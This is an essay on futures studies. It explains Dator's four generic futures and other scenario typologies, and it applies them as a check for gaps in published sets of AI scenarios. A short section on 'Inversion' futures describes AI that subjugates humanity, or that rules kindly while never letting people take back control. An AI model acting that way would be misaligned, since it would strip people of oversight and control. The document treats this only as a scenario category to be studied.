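# Generic futures as a check on missing AI scenarios

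## Dator's four generic futures and the check for missing scenarios

Generic futures are four broad classes of ideas about the future: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii arrived at them by collecting and sorting what people say and write about the future. Researchers in futures studies, the field that compares such ideas, mostly use the four classes to write new scenarios. They can also check a set of published scenarios for gaps by sorting the scenarios into the classes and seeing whether any class stays empty. Governments, think tanks and individual researchers have published many sets of scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI). An empty class in such a set may be a sensible choice, or it may mean that the authors never thought of a whole kind of outcome.

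### How a varied set can still be narrow

*Module 6 Scenarios and Results* (2018), training material from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, defines a scenario roughly as a description of a plausible alternative future. Candy's *The Futures of Everyday Life*, a dissertation that Dator supervised, credits Herman Kahn, a futurist at the think tanks RAND and the Hudson Institute, with borrowing the term from Hollywood, where "scenario" was the older word for a screenplay. Candy finds the origin apt because a screenplay is plainly one story among many possible ones.

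A scenario set is a group of scenarios published together as alternatives to one another. It is meant to spread the reader's attention over the range of things that could happen, but a set can look varied and still fail to do this.

A hypothetical transport ministry has four scenarios for 2050. In the first, oil stays cheap and people keep driving petrol cars. In the second, electric cars become dominant. In the third, driverless taxis replace private cars, and in the fourth, a foreign company owns the whole network. The scenarios differ in technology and ownership, but they all belong to one class because in each of them people travel more every year on an expanding road network. A minister could read all four and feel well briefed, even though none includes an economic breakdown that reduces traffic or a public decision to travel less.

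Slaughter (1998), in *Futures beyond dystopia*, similarly complained that most writing on the near future fell into just two groups. In one, growth and development continue uninterrupted and humankind overcomes the limits of the Earth. Candy takes up the complaint and describes the usual choice as one between utopia and dystopia. He argues that adding positions between the two doesn't help much, because they all still lie on a single line from good to bad. To notice that a set of scenarios is narrow, a reader needs an account of the other ways futures can differ. A typology, which sorts scenarios into a small number of classes, is one such account, and Dator's is the best known.

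### How Dator arrived at four

Dator helped to set up North America's first academic programme in futures studies, at the University of Hawaii in 1972, according to The Tyee's *What 1970s Can Teach Us About Inventing New Economy* (2014). He tells the story of the four classes in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), named after the approach that he and his colleagues developed at the university's Manoa campus. He recalls that he started out as something of a positivist, believing that there was one true future and that he could predict it with good data and the right models.

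Dator found many confident forecasts that contradicted one another. Some writers expected new technology to move society from an industrial to a post-industrial stage, and they welcomed the change. Others warned just as convincingly about overpopulation, pollution and the exhaustion of energy supplies. Some ignored all of this and wrote about settling space, or about a fully automated world without work, perhaps with artificially intelligent and genetically engineered beings. Others focused on poverty, rights, ethnicity and gender. Each forecast made sense once he accepted its premises, and he found no way to tell which one was true.

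So he gave up on predicting and began to collect "images of the future", meaning the pictures of the future that people hold and act on. (Candy traces the idea to the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, who wrote a two-volume history of such images in the 1950s.) Dator read politicians' statements and the long-range plans of companies and public bodies, and worked out what future was assumed in laws and regulations. He went through science fiction, opinion polls, books about the future, and the last chapters of books on other subjects, where authors tend to speculate. More and more of the material came from his own students and from audiences around the world.

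Dator tried many ways of organising images of the future, including other futurists' schemes, and concluded that nearly all of them fell into one of four groups "and no more". He calls the groups generic because the images in each share a basis in theory, method and data. Two scenarios therefore belong together if they rest on the same view of how the world works, even if their stories look nothing alike.

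Bengston, Dator and colleagues (2016), in *Alternative Futures for Forest-Based Nanomaterials*, call the number four the result of intensive empirical research. But in the 2009 essay Dator doesn't report how many images he sorted, gives no rule for images that seemed to fit two groups, and doesn't mention anyone else sorting the same material, so readers have to take his word that there was no fifth group. In an earlier article, "The Future Lies Behind!" (1998), he admits that any sorting "does violence to the richness" of the images people hold, and that other futurists have sorted them differently. The Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, quotes that article at length in *A Methodological Interlude*. It seems fair to treat the four classes as a proposal from someone who had read an enormous amount, and not as a measured fact about human thought.

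### The four classes and the reasons people give for them

The classes are easiest to remember as an argument among people who expect different futures. *The Futures Of Everyday Life*, reading notes on Candy's dissertation by the arts and research network FoAM, gives his version. Western societies traditionally tell a story of growth. More and more people reply that endless growth in a finite system is impossible, and they foresee collapse. Others, who accept that growth can't last but don't want collapse, call for restraint. And some expect a change so drastic that it overturns the assumptions of the whole argument. Dator described the argument in much the same way in August 2011, in a speech to officials planning Hawaii's response to climate change, later printed by the Hawaii Office of Planning. He attributed the last position to Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who expects accelerating technology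 to end in a "Singularity".

In continued growth, the present system keeps expanding along its current lines. Dator calls this the official view of all modern governments, schools and organisations, which aim to keep the economy growing forever. It is by far the most common of the four futures, since almost every official statement about the future assumes it. Continued growth needn't go well for most people. For the 2011 workshop, Dator's students and staff wrote a continued-growth scenario as a shareholder update from the year 2060. The company has bought a controlling interest in the University of Hawaii and expects to profit from the rising sea, and the richest 0.05% of residents hold more than 90% of the island's wealth.

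Collapse means that the system breaks down to a lower level or ends, from whatever cause. People who expect it usually argue that an economy can't keep growing on a finite planet, but Dator's much longer list of causes includes moral decay, a failure of will or imagination, invasion, pandemics and meteors. His texts differ on how far collapse can go. In 2009 he included the extinction of all humans, with a worldwide dark age as the milder case. The short definitions in the 2011 workshop report exclude extinction and cover only a fall to a lower stage of development. The 2009 wording is better for checking AI scenarios, because under the narrower wording a future in which humanity dies out would have no obvious class.

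Dator partly explains why scenario sets lack collapse. For most of his career, people did not want to consider the collapse of their own organisation or community, and even futurists who used similar classes left it out because clients disliked it. After the 2008 financial crisis, attitudes changed so much that he wondered whether collapse was becoming the new official view. Neither attitude is much evidence of how likely collapse is.

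Some advocates of discipline think continued growth is undesirable because it destroys places, practices and values that matter more to them than new possessions. Others would welcome more growth, given how much poverty there is, but think that energy, resources and the planet's capacity to absorb waste will run out. Both groups want society to limit growth and order itself around survival, fair distribution or some fundamental value. Dator's examples of such values range from "aloha" and Christian charity to Juche, the state ideology of North Korea. Bengston and colleagues caution that not all disciplined futures are sustainable, although all sustainable futures are disciplined. They also warn that discipline may bring authoritarian rule, though it can be voluntary, as when people join a religious order. In all these versions the limits are deliberate, so a slump that happens to reduce consumption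 wouldn't qualify.

In transformation futures, something different in kind replaces the present system, and possibly present humanity. In 2009 Dator described this class almost entirely through technology: robotics and AI, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, the settlement of space, and eventually "posthuman" life on an artificial Earth. His 1998 version also included a "high spirit" variety beside the "high tech" one, and specified that new forms of belief, behaviour and organisation emerge, rather than older ones returning. This helps distinguish a spiritual transformation from a disciplined society built on traditional faith. Bengston and colleagues restored the spiritual variety in 2016.

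Dator's school classes some scenarios with powerful AI as continued growth, even though AI is near the top of his list of transforming technologies. The company in the Hawaiian growth scenario is about to install an AI network for security forecasting and defence strategy. In the growth scenario that Bengston and colleagues wrote for American forestry in 2050, AI is one of several fields that create vast new industries and revive old ones. Both scenarios count as growth rather than transformation because the technology supports a familiar kind of economy.

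### The "new beginnings" revision

Around 2013 Dator began to argue that some changes had gone so far that they belonged in all four futures. *Four images of the future*, an article that grew out of a talk in New Zealand, named energy, the economy, the environment and government. *"New beginnings" within a new normal for the four futures* (Dator, 2014) went further and argued that one episode of human history was over. That episode had depended on cheap and abundant energy, a benign environment, effective government and continued economic growth. Dator called the end of these conditions a "new normal" and argued that futurists had to build it into every alternative.

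Dator presented collapse as good news. In a blog post titled *Four Storylines for the future*, the consultant Bremer quotes a passage in which Dator looks forward to the moment when old beliefs and policies stop working and everybody has to become a social inventor. By 2016 the class was called "Collapse (New Beginnings)", and Bengston and colleagues complained that people find it easy to imagine extinction but oddly hard to imagine humans thriving after a catastrophe.

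If the end of continued economic growth is part of every future, it's hard to see what the continued-growth class still contains. The forestry scenarios suggest that Dator and his co-authors applied the revision only in part. Their growth scenario has a badly damaged climate, with historic sea level rise in the 2030s, but it also has cheap energy from polar oil, shale gas and nuclear fission, and an economy that recovers from its low point and keeps growing. They kept the environmental part of the "new normal" and dropped the parts about energy and growth. So the revision seems to have changed the tone of the collapse class much more than the borders between classes, and the 2009 definitions remain usable.

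### Rules for a set

Along with the definitions, Dator gives rules for a good set of scenarios. The central one is that a set must contain at least one example of each generic future. It may contain more than four scenarios if current concerns call for it, but he advises against leaving out any of the four classes.

Dator also forbids the labels "best case", "worst case" and "most likely". Each class has good and bad features, and some people do well in every disaster (he points out how many lawyers, doctors and police officers already earn their living from other people's disasters). In his workshops, the organisers place people in a future they did not choose and ask them to make the best of it. The rule also helps with coverage, because authors who think in terms of best and worst tend to write one pleasant scenario, one unpleasant one and something in between, which can easily leave out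 the discipline class. Dator bans "most likely" because he holds that all four classes are equally probable in the long run. He states this in the essay without arguing for it, and plenty of scenario writers would disagree. A check for missing classes requires only the weaker assumption that no class is so improbable that authors can ignore it without saying why.

The rule that excludes most sets is that high, medium and low versions of one set of variables do not count as alternatives, and neither do five or seven versions. Policy Horizons Canada lists this kind of set among the common methods under the name "three bears", with one scenario each for small, medium and large change. Dator says he means a distinction, not a criticism. His reason is that the generic futures differ in their picture of what the world is like, in what counts as knowledge about it and often in what people owe one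 another. Forecasts of 1%, 2% and 3% growth do not differ in any of these ways.

Bengston and colleagues turn this into a working procedure. They first identify the forces that have driven change in their subject, such as technology, population or energy, and then give each force a different value in each of the four futures. The Hawaiian scenarios for 2060 show how far apart the results can lie, even when all of them have to deal with climate change:

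- In continued growth, it is a business opportunity. The company sells insurance to people who lost everything in a hurricane.
- In discipline, the government rations resources through a personal access card, and companies carry "ecological debt" on their balance sheets.
- In collapse, environmental disasters and shortages of food and other resources leave the islands more isolated, and communities go back to traditional ways of doing things.
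- In transformation, people speed climate change up on purpose, adapt themselves through genetics and cybernetics, and build cities on and under the ocean.

No amount of turning a single dial from low to high would produce these four.

Another popular method is the 2×2 matrix, which takes two uncertainties and gives a scenario for each combination of outcomes. The UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, offers a variant of the four classes (with "new equilibrium" in place of discipline) and recommends it over the matrix because it explores more broadly. That sounds right in principle, since scenarios in a matrix can fall into the same class, but the evidence is thin. FoAM's *scenario methods*, another collection of notes, quotes a comparison of four methods, including the matrix and Dator's, which found that they yield different narratives and insights. The same passage says that little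 of the literature evaluates what each method is good for.

Dator calls his method of writing scenarios "deductive forecasting". A forecaster starts from one of the generic futures and deduces what a particular thing would be like in it. His example in 1998 was the family, which will have certain characteristics if society keeps growing and others if it collapses. The same applies to any role, institution or value. The deduction is also supposed to start from facts. Bengston and colleagues insist that a research paper or other evidence must support every detail of every scenario, so that the futurist doesn't simply invent things as a novelist would.

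### The images Dator leaves out

Dator makes one exception to his claim that everything fits into four generic futures, which is for "flat" images, where past, present and future are essentially the same. (He also sets aside the fatalistic *que sera, sera* view that the future is in God's hands and nobody can know it.) In the 2011 speech he said that humans lived with a flat future for tens of thousands of years, that it served them well, and that people are probably biologically adapted to it. He leaves it out because he thinks the conditions for it have gone. In his view, laboratories produce new technologies every day, which change how people behave and then what they believe, so a plan that assumes an unchanging world is likely to fail.

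That is an argument about the present state of the world, and it could turn out wrong. Dator partly concedes this when he writes that things might "settle down" eventually, though he expects them to stay unsettled until either catastrophe or "vision and policies" stop the change. In his scheme, a halt through catastrophe is collapse, and a halt through deliberate policy looks like discipline. But change could also fade out without a breakdown or a decision, because the remaining improvements are too hard or too expensive. This kind of stagnation doesn't fit any of his classes. Continued growth doesn't cover it, since Dator renames that class "renewed economic growth" when the economy is already stagnating, which makes stagnation the thing people hope to leave behind.

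Candy, a member of Dator's own school, accepts that relative stasis can happen, though none of the four classes covers it. He pictures possible futures as a cone that widens with time, and adds in a footnote that this picture allows for long periods in which comparatively little happens, as in the Middle Ages relative to the Renaissance.

This gap is ambiguous in AI scenarios because "stagnation" can refer to AI capability or to society. AI capability might stop improving while society keeps growing, or changes a great deal, using the systems it already has. A scenario is flat in Dator's sense only if society itself stands still.

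### The check, and a worked example

The check for missing scenarios is deductive forecasting in reverse: a reader begins with finished scenarios and works back to their classes. IFTF suggests an informal version at the end of its post, where it invites readers to sort the images they meet in the news and in conversation and to notice which class is most common. With the steps written out, it goes like this:

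1. Choose a typology, and do so before looking for gaps, so that the classes don't bend to fit the set.
2. Code each scenario, which means assigning it to a class by a stated rule. The rule has to fix the level, that is, whether the code describes one sector (such as the AI industry) or society as a whole.
3. Tally the scenarios in each class.
4. Look for empty classes. A set in which every class has at least one scenario has full coverage.
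5. Ask whether each gap is justified.

The last step takes the most judgement. Dator's workshops look 20 to 50 years ahead by default, and he allows that accurate prediction may be possible for narrow, near-term questions. A set of scenarios about the next 18 months could therefore reasonably leave out posthuman life on an artificial Earth. Clients finding collapse depressing would not be a good reason to leave it out.

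The first case is a set of five scenarios that Dator wrote for students at the International Space University in Strasbourg. He says that two of them are versions of continued growth. He doesn't label the other three in the essay, but he insists that all four classes must appear, and the texts leave little doubt about which class each scenario belongs to.

| Future | What society is like | Class |
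| --- | --- | --- |
| American hegemony | The United States dominates by military might, restricts individual rights at home and trades only with nations that support its interests | Continued growth |
| Corporate megalopolises | Global corporations are the real rulers; more people than ever are well off, and there is a gigantic underclass | Continued growth |
| Long depression | Terrorism, the response to it and environmental change have wrecked the economy; the rich live in walled cities | Collapse |
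| Self-sufficient communities | After a short dark age, small communities live by their own beliefs and trade only for the sake of goodwill | Discipline |
| Artificial workers | Artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work; the old economic and political systems have gone | Transformation |

The tally is two, one, one and one. No class is empty, so there is no gap to justify and the set passes.

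If Dator had handed out only the two continued-growth futures, the students would have compared a world of rival power blocs under an aggressive superpower with a world in which nation-states no longer exist. The two are close to opposites on most political questions, so the discussion would surely have been lively, but three of the four classes would still have had no scenario.

The example also shows where the coding can go wrong. The text of the American-hegemony future doesn't mention economic growth, but it does mention an emphasis on common values "derived from the Bible", severe limits on individual rights, and a rule that only a few loyal citizens may own property. In 1998 Dator had defined discipline as a society organised around overarching values, which might be traditional, ideologically correct or God-given. A reader using that definition could reasonably code this future as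 discipline. The full set would still pass, with one scenario in continued growth and two in discipline. Without the self-sufficient communities, however, the result would depend on the disputed code, because discipline would have one member under the 1998 definition but none under Dator's coding.

The self-sufficient communities raise a different problem, since their world has already been through an economic, environmental and political collapse. Similarly, in the Hawaiian discipline scenario, the world loses a third of its population before rationing begins. Dator and his students evidently code a scenario by the society it ends with. Someone who coded by the worst event instead would classify both scenarios as collapse and conclude that the Hawaiian set has no discipline scenario.

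Dator's codes apply to whole societies. Although he headed the five texts "Futures for Space", none of them mentions space. Each describes a society, and he left the students to work out what would happen to space travel in it. Coding only the space sector might give a quite different tally, since a long depression and a network of villages that barely trade could both mean no launches.

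## Other typologies of the future and whether four classes are enough

Dator's classes need some adjustment to apply to a single industry instead of a whole society. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, credits Dator with the idea and says his own main change was to "genericize" the classes into patterns of change that any topic can follow. The topic, or "domain", can be as broad as the future of AI or as narrow as the future of e-bikes. Hines treats a domain as a system, by which he means roughly the established rules of the game, and the classes describe what can happen to those rules.

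### The Houston version

*Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (Hines, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that look similar to Dator's but are much looser.

| Dator's class | Houston class | What the Houston class no longer requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued growth | Baseline, or continuation: present trends go on without major disturbance | Growth |
| Collapse | Collapse: the system gets stuck in dysfunction, for example in a recession | A fall to a lower level of society, or extinction |
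| Discipline | New equilibrium: the system meets a challenge and compromises in order to save itself | Limits on growth, or a guiding value |
| Transformation | Transformation: the old system can't survive, and one with new rules emerges | Change on the scale of a whole society |

"Collapse" now means something much milder than it did in Dator's typology. Hines and colleagues examined old scenario sets, including Dator's own 1999 futures for Hawaii, which run to 2030, and judged that Hawaii had already moved from baseline to collapse. That judgment is hard to justify under Dator's definition.

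The milder class, Houston collapse, at least includes stagnation, which has no place in Dator's scheme. It covers a growing economy that stops growing, since Hines and colleagues give economic stagnation as an example. An economy that is already flat and stays flat is presumably the baseline. If AI capability stops improving, the AI industry might count as collapsed while society carries on as before.

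The change from discipline to new equilibrium matters most for finding gaps. Hines and colleagues illustrate new equilibrium with the Great Recession rescue of banks and companies, which was meant to restart growth. *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* (Felknor, Streit and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, uses the Houston classes to write scenarios and gives an even milder example. In its new equilibrium, many organisations mix office and remote work, better data security makes this easier, and workers keep their benefits when they change jobs, none of which limits growth.

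A set of scenarios that Hines wrote for Dow Chemical in 2004 goes further. In one of its two new-equilibrium scenarios, Caspian oil creates vast new supplies, and chemical production shifts to the Middle East, Russia and Central Asia. In the other, Asian companies learn to copy specialty chemicals cheaply, and by 2020 they threaten to dominate global growth. Dator would surely class both as continued growth that benefits different regions and companies.

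New equilibrium includes some futures that discipline doesn't, but it leaves out part of discipline. Hines and colleagues write that Dator originally proposed two types of transformation, one technological and one driven by values, and they equate the second with discipline. This is an odd reading of his 2009 essay, which makes discipline a class of its own. Hines and colleagues then widened transformation to include social, political, economic and environmental change. A society that abandons economic growth for a religious or ecological ideal has new rules, so it would probably count as a transformation in the Houston typology. Only the gentler kinds of restraint, which leave the existing system in place, belong in new equilibrium.

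### How the choice of typology creates or removes a gap

Suppose that a think tank publishes four AI scenarios:

- AI companies keep growing, and the economy grows with them.
- A financial crash ruins the AI companies and starts a long depression.
- After a serious accident, companies and governments negotiate safety standards for AI. Some products disappear, and steady growth resumes.
- AI systems take over nearly all work, and the present economic and political system disappears.

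The set covers all the Houston classes. The third scenario fits new equilibrium because the AI industry faces a challenge and gives up something to preserve the rest. Under Dator's classes, the first and third scenarios are both continued growth, and no scenario fits discipline. A version of the third scenario in which governments capped computing power and accepted slower growth to keep AI under control would fit discipline too.

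The same thing happens with published sets of scenarios. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* (Streit, Felknor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed scenarios about the future of work. It used broadened definitions close to Houston's and called new equilibrium "constraint". One set came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In its continuation scenario, governments try to repair inequality with high taxes on wealth. In its constraint scenario, "Multipolar", low interest rates, private credit and lifelong learning let governments concentrate on creating new jobs and industries and regulating technology. In its transformation scenario, cities, businesses and governments use technology against climate change and food scarcity, and new national policies regulate nonstandard work and put private data to public use.

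By that coding, which uses broad definitions, the OECD set lacks only collapse. Under Dator's definitions, "Multipolar" would count as continued growth, because creating new industries is close to the opposite of limiting growth. That would leave the set without a discipline scenario too. The transformation scenario might not qualify either, since it describes ambitious reform rather than a society different in kind. The set would therefore lack two or three of the four classes.

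In a set of scenarios from the Millennium Project, another foresight group, which class is missing depends on the choice of typology. Streit and colleagues found a continuation, a collapse and a transformation, so the missing class was new equilibrium. But in the transformation scenario, governments prepare for AI in the workplace, work out how to phase in a universal basic income, and arrive at a "steady-state economy", which normally means one that no longer grows. If people in that future stopped growth on purpose, a reader could classify the scenario as discipline, and the missing class would be transformation.

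A wide class is easy to fill, so filling it proves less. In the Houston version, mild regulation is enough to fill new equilibrium, so a check that uses this version will seldom reveal that nobody has written about serious restraint. Dator's version is better for finding that gap. An empty new equilibrium class in the Houston version is still informative, because it means the scenario writers haven't imagined any pressure strong enough to make the industry compromise.

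### Attempts to test the number four

Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, wrote that Dator's claim that four classes hold nearly all images of the future was still untested. They complained that futurists used the classes widely but hardly questioned them. In their view, a test would establish whether the four can "parsimoniously explain the variation of human imagination". Such a test would look for images that fit no class and for classes that group together images with important differences.

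Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, used text-analysis software to pull material for each of Dator's four classes out of documents about the future, and then turned the material into scenarios by hand. They tried the method on the future of work and reported that it saved a great deal of time without making the scenarios worse. The method could not have found a fifth class, because they fixed the four in advance and used the software only to find material for them.

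The 2024 Houston study comes closer to a test, though it was designed for another purpose. Hines and colleagues collected more than 100 scenario sets, matched each scenario to a Houston class, and rated the fit as high, medium or low. They dropped any set with a low-fitting scenario and kept 78. So more than a fifth of the sets contained at least one scenario that didn't fit well, even though the Houston classes are broad. Some of those scenarios may have been vague or badly written. The paper doesn't describe them, though they are the ones a critic of the four classes would most want to see.

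A more direct test would have several people independently sort a large collection of images into Dator's four classes plus "other". The number in "other" would show how much the scheme leaves out. *Instant Futures*, a study of stories that students wrote about undesirable futures, has similar categories for leftovers in a scheme of its own. The researchers arrived at seven categories by repeatedly reading 88 stories. Five are named after popular science fiction works, such as *WALL-E*, one is for stories without any visible science fiction motif, and one is for rare influences.

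### Six classes from science fiction films

In *The six scenario archetypes framework*, Fergnani and Song (2020) tried to build a new set of classes by studying 140 films set in the future. They used grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of fitting it into existing ones, and arrived at six classes. The Cherryflava blog post *Science fiction can help us explore the future better* quotes their definitions and adds a film for each class. The last column of the table compares the definitions with Dator's.

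| Class | What happens | Example | Nearest class in Dator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth & Decay | Corporations rule, technology advances, and living conditions or values decay | *Ready Player One* | Continued growth |
| Threats & New Hopes | Life is much like today, but a catastrophe is coming and humanity unites to stop it | *Transcendence* | Depends on the ending |
| Wasteworlds | A catastrophe has already happened, and scattered survivors struggle for resources | *Mad Max: Fury Road* | Collapse |
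| The Powers That Be | After a disaster, a dictatorship uses technology to control people and prevent another one | *Aeon Flux* | Discipline, in its authoritarian form |
| Disarray | Crime, war, poverty, infertility or disease plagues a society that is otherwise little changed | *Children of Men* | Collapse, if the damage is deep enough |
| Inversion | A superior being or civilisation outpaces or subjugates humanity | *A Quiet Place* | Transformation or collapse |

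Most of the six are subdivisions of Dator's classes. Wasteworlds covers societies in ruins, while Disarray covers those in terrible shape but not ruined. Threats & New Hopes is a kind of plot in which people try to prevent a disaster, and it doesn't specify what society is like afterwards. Dator evidently classifies scenarios by the society they end with, so a scenario of this kind can't be placed in one of his classes until its ending is known.

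None of the six classes has room for voluntary discipline or for a transformation that most people enjoy. This is because the sample consists of feature films, which need conflict, and a peaceful society that has agreed to live within its limits doesn't offer much of it. *Beyond archetypes* (Lee, 2021) points out that five of the six classes involve catastrophic change, and that they are full of disasters and of rebels fighting dominant powers. A set of AI scenarios could cover all six classes and still contain no future that a government would want to aim for.

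Lee, a novelist and researcher, objects to the whole exercise. Lee argues that this kind of empirical sorting can't discover the images in the human imagination, and that a class containing *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* loses what is distinctive about each film. The second objection is true of any typology. A check for missing scenarios discards detail on purpose, and the loss is acceptable as long as the reader wasn't looking for the discarded detail.

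Lee also raises a more serious objection. Science fiction usually begins with a dramatic new technology that changes the world, but Lee cites the historian David Edgerton, who argues that most innovations fail or succeed only in part. Lee's counterexample is David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, in which people take up video calls, become anxious about how they look, buy masks and filters to hide behind, and finally abandon the technology. In a comparable AI scenario, companies would spend enormous sums on products that people try and then drop, and society would end up roughly where it began. None of the six film classes describes this. Under Dator's scheme, it would count as continued growth if the rest of the economy kept expanding, and the tally would not reflect the disappointment with AI.

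### Human subordination to machines

Inversion covers futures that Dator's classes don't single out, in which humanity is "outpaced or subjugated by a superior civilisation, agent, or organism". An AI system could be such an agent. The definition also allows for subtler rule by a supervisor with whom humans ought not to interfere, such as an AI that governs people kindly and never lets them take back control.

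According to Cherryflava, however, this class corresponds to the alien genre in cinema, so its typical rulers are not machines. In *A Quiet Place*, the superior beings are predators that hunt people. Films about AI also appear in other classes. *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, is in Growth & Decay. *Transcendence*, in which a scientist's uploaded mind becomes dangerously powerful, is Cherryflava's example of Threats & New Hopes. A film belongs in Inversion only if something else dominates humanity, so a powerful AI that has not displaced humanity isn't enough.

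Dator's four classes can cover every AI future and still be too coarse. A future in which AI rules over living humans would normally be a transformation, and one in which it kills them all would be a collapse. But a future in which AI does nearly all the work and people remain in charge is also a transformation. A set of scenarios whose only transformation is this last one would pass the check for missing classes, even if people don't lose control in any of its scenarios.

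A reader can fix this by keeping Dator's four classes and asking of every transformation scenario whether humans can still overrule the machines at the end. That separates the two cases without adding the other five film classes and their bias towards disaster.

### Typologies that sort by other things

The number of classes depends on what a typology is meant to distinguish. *The Futures of Digital Democracy* uses a scheme by the cultural theorist Raymond Williams, which has four types of story about the future, each with a utopian and a dystopian form, making eight in total. *Scenario Archetypes*, by Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, sorts more than 160 published scenarios using a structure from the Global Scenario Group that begins with three types of world.

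Clement Bezold's "aspirational futures" (2009), which Hines and colleagues list among the descendants of Dator's method, sorts scenarios by people's hopes and fears. One scenario follows conventional expectations, another shows serious problems getting worse, and at least one more shows people coming close to achieving their highest aims. Organisations that want to agree on a goal may find this useful, but it comes close to the "best case" and "worst case" labels that Dator forbids. A set with an ordinary AI future, an AI disaster and two wonderful AI futures would satisfy Bezold's scheme even if both wonderful futures were transformations and nobody had considered restraint.

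Nobody has shown that Dator's four classes are exhaustive, and his own exception for flat futures suggests that they aren't. The Houston classes come closer to covering every future because they mostly describe what happens to a system, which can carry on, malfunction, adapt or give way to another. But this also makes them vague, as the Dow Chemical scenarios show. For checking a set of scenarios, Dator's narrower classes plus an "other" class seem better than a scheme in which everything fits some class.

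The choice of scenario-writing method also affects what authors imagine. Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz (2009), whose comparison FoAM's notes quote, ran four methods on the same material and got different stories. That is a good reason to be suspicious of any set of scenarios that comes from a single method. But the comparison was too small to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the participants, the organisers or the subject, and different stories don't necessarily belong to different classes. Twelve years later, Streit and colleagues still found no clear evidence that any one approach to foresight was better than the others.

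### Which classes belong to which time horizon

In teaching and consulting, Hines and his team noticed that some classes seemed to belong to the near future and others to the distant future. They used the 78 sets to check this. They combined the Houston classes with the Three Horizons framework, which divides the future of a domain into three periods. Horizon 1 is the next three to five years, when the present system still dominates. Horizon 2 is a period of disruption, typically about ten years out, and Horizon 3 is everything beyond it, when a new system has taken over. The team expected domains to begin in the baseline, pass through either collapse or new equilibrium, and end in transformation.

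The team looked at what had happened in the real world since the scenarios were written and judged which class each domain had reached. They did not count which classes appeared in the sets. Only 25 of the 78 sets had reached their end dates, so the team reported those separately.

| Class the domain had reached | All 78 sets | The 25 sets past their end date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 33% | 12% |
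| Collapse or new equilibrium | 58% | 68% |
| Transformation | 9% | 20% |

Seven of the 78 domains had transformed. Five had first gone through new equilibrium, one had gone through something between new equilibrium and collapse, and one, demand for broadband, had moved directly from the baseline to transformation. None had gone through a clear collapse, which surprised the team because people often say that big changes need a crisis.

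These results are weaker evidence about timing than they look. The team decided beforehand to assign the baseline to Horizon 1, collapse and new equilibrium to Horizon 2, and transformation to Horizon 3. A domain therefore "reached" Horizon 3 whenever the team judged that it had transformed, whether that took ten years or thirty. The team also assumed that every domain started in the baseline, which built in part of the expected order.

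The judgements are open to dispute. Hines and colleagues write that the big hotel companies survived Airbnb and operate much as before, and that Covid jolted existing systems without collapsing them. Yet they list the lodging industry as having moved from baseline to collapse between 2009 and 2020. Hines also found 21 of the candidate sets among his own past projects, so he helped to compare real outcomes with scenarios he had worked on. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective and that they found no clear guidance on when a domain has moved from one horizon to the next.

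The study offers little evidence on whether AI scenarios that stop at 2030 can leave out transformation. As of 2026, that date is four years away, well inside Horizon 1, while the 25 completed sets covered periods of 10 to 16 years. One domain in five transformed, which is too many to ignore, but the bar was low. For the chemical industry, transformation meant becoming an innovative business that depended less on oil and gas. Replacing the whole of present society is a much larger change, and the study gives no reason to expect it within a decade.

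How long a change takes also depends on when the count starts. Hines and colleagues count from the first weak signs of a change, which gives more than 30 years for 3D printing, self-driving vehicles and AI avatars. Research on AI began in the 1950s, so by the same count a transformation in 2030 would have taken more than 70 years, and their argument that change is usually slow would not rule it out. Authors who leave transformation out of a set of scenarios for 2030 need a reason specific to AI, such as a limit on computing power or on how fast companies can adopt new systems.

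A short horizon is an even weaker excuse for leaving out collapse. The team placed seven of the 25 domains in that class, and although the Houston version of collapse is mild, a financial crash or a war can do much more damage within a year. The study doesn't cover discipline, because the Houston classes don't include it, but deliberate limits can also arrive quickly, as they did in 2020, when many governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks.

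## How environmental scenarios were sorted, and what sorting requires

Environmental researchers have been sorting published scenarios for more than twenty years, mostly into classes they devised themselves. They found that scenario writers hardly ever use one of these classes, and that many scenarios could plausibly go in more than one.

### Three worlds and six scenarios

Much of this work builds on the Global Scenario Group (GSG), an international team set up in 1995 by two environmental research bodies, the Tellus Institute and the Stockholm Environment Institute. Hunt and colleagues summarise the group's scheme, which began in 1997 with three types of world. In Conventional Worlds, today's institutions and values last. In Great Transitions, new values lead to a different kind of development. In Barbarization, society fragments and its institutions fail. Over the next few years, the group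 developed two scenarios for each type.

| World | Scenario | What happens | Nearest class in Dator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | Market Forces | Free markets and free trade drive growth; inequality and environmental damage increase | Continued growth |
| Conventional | Policy Reform | Governments push hard for sustainability and against poverty; consumer values stay the same | Continued growth |
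| Great Transitions | New Sustainability Paradigm | People consume less and value solidarity more, within a connected world | Discipline, or a transformation of values |
| Great Transitions | Eco-Communalism | Small, self-reliant communities live with little growth and face-to-face democracy | Discipline |
| Barbarization | Fortress World | Elites in protected enclaves control resources and an impoverished majority | Collapse |
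| Barbarization | Breakdown | Conflict spreads until institutions disintegrate and technology regresses | Collapse |

The matches in the last column are approximate. Policy Reform resembles discipline because its governments constrain the global economy for social and environmental ends, but the economy still gets stronger and people behave much as before. Fortress World has an authoritarian government, as some disciplined societies do, but wealth and public institutions are eroding and most people are poor. Fortress World closely resembles Dator's long depression, in which the rich live in walled cities.

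The group calculated detailed figures for four of its six scenarios, leaving out Breakdown and Eco-Communalism. Paul Raskin, the president of Tellus, explained that the group found Eco-Communalism implausible in a world where countries increasingly depended on each other.

### Sorting more than 160 scenarios

Hunt and colleagues worked on Urban Futures, a British research project that tested whether today's sustainability measures would still work in 40 years. They wanted to know whether they had to write new scenarios for the tests. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011, and sorted more than 160 of them into the GSG's classes by reading the narratives.

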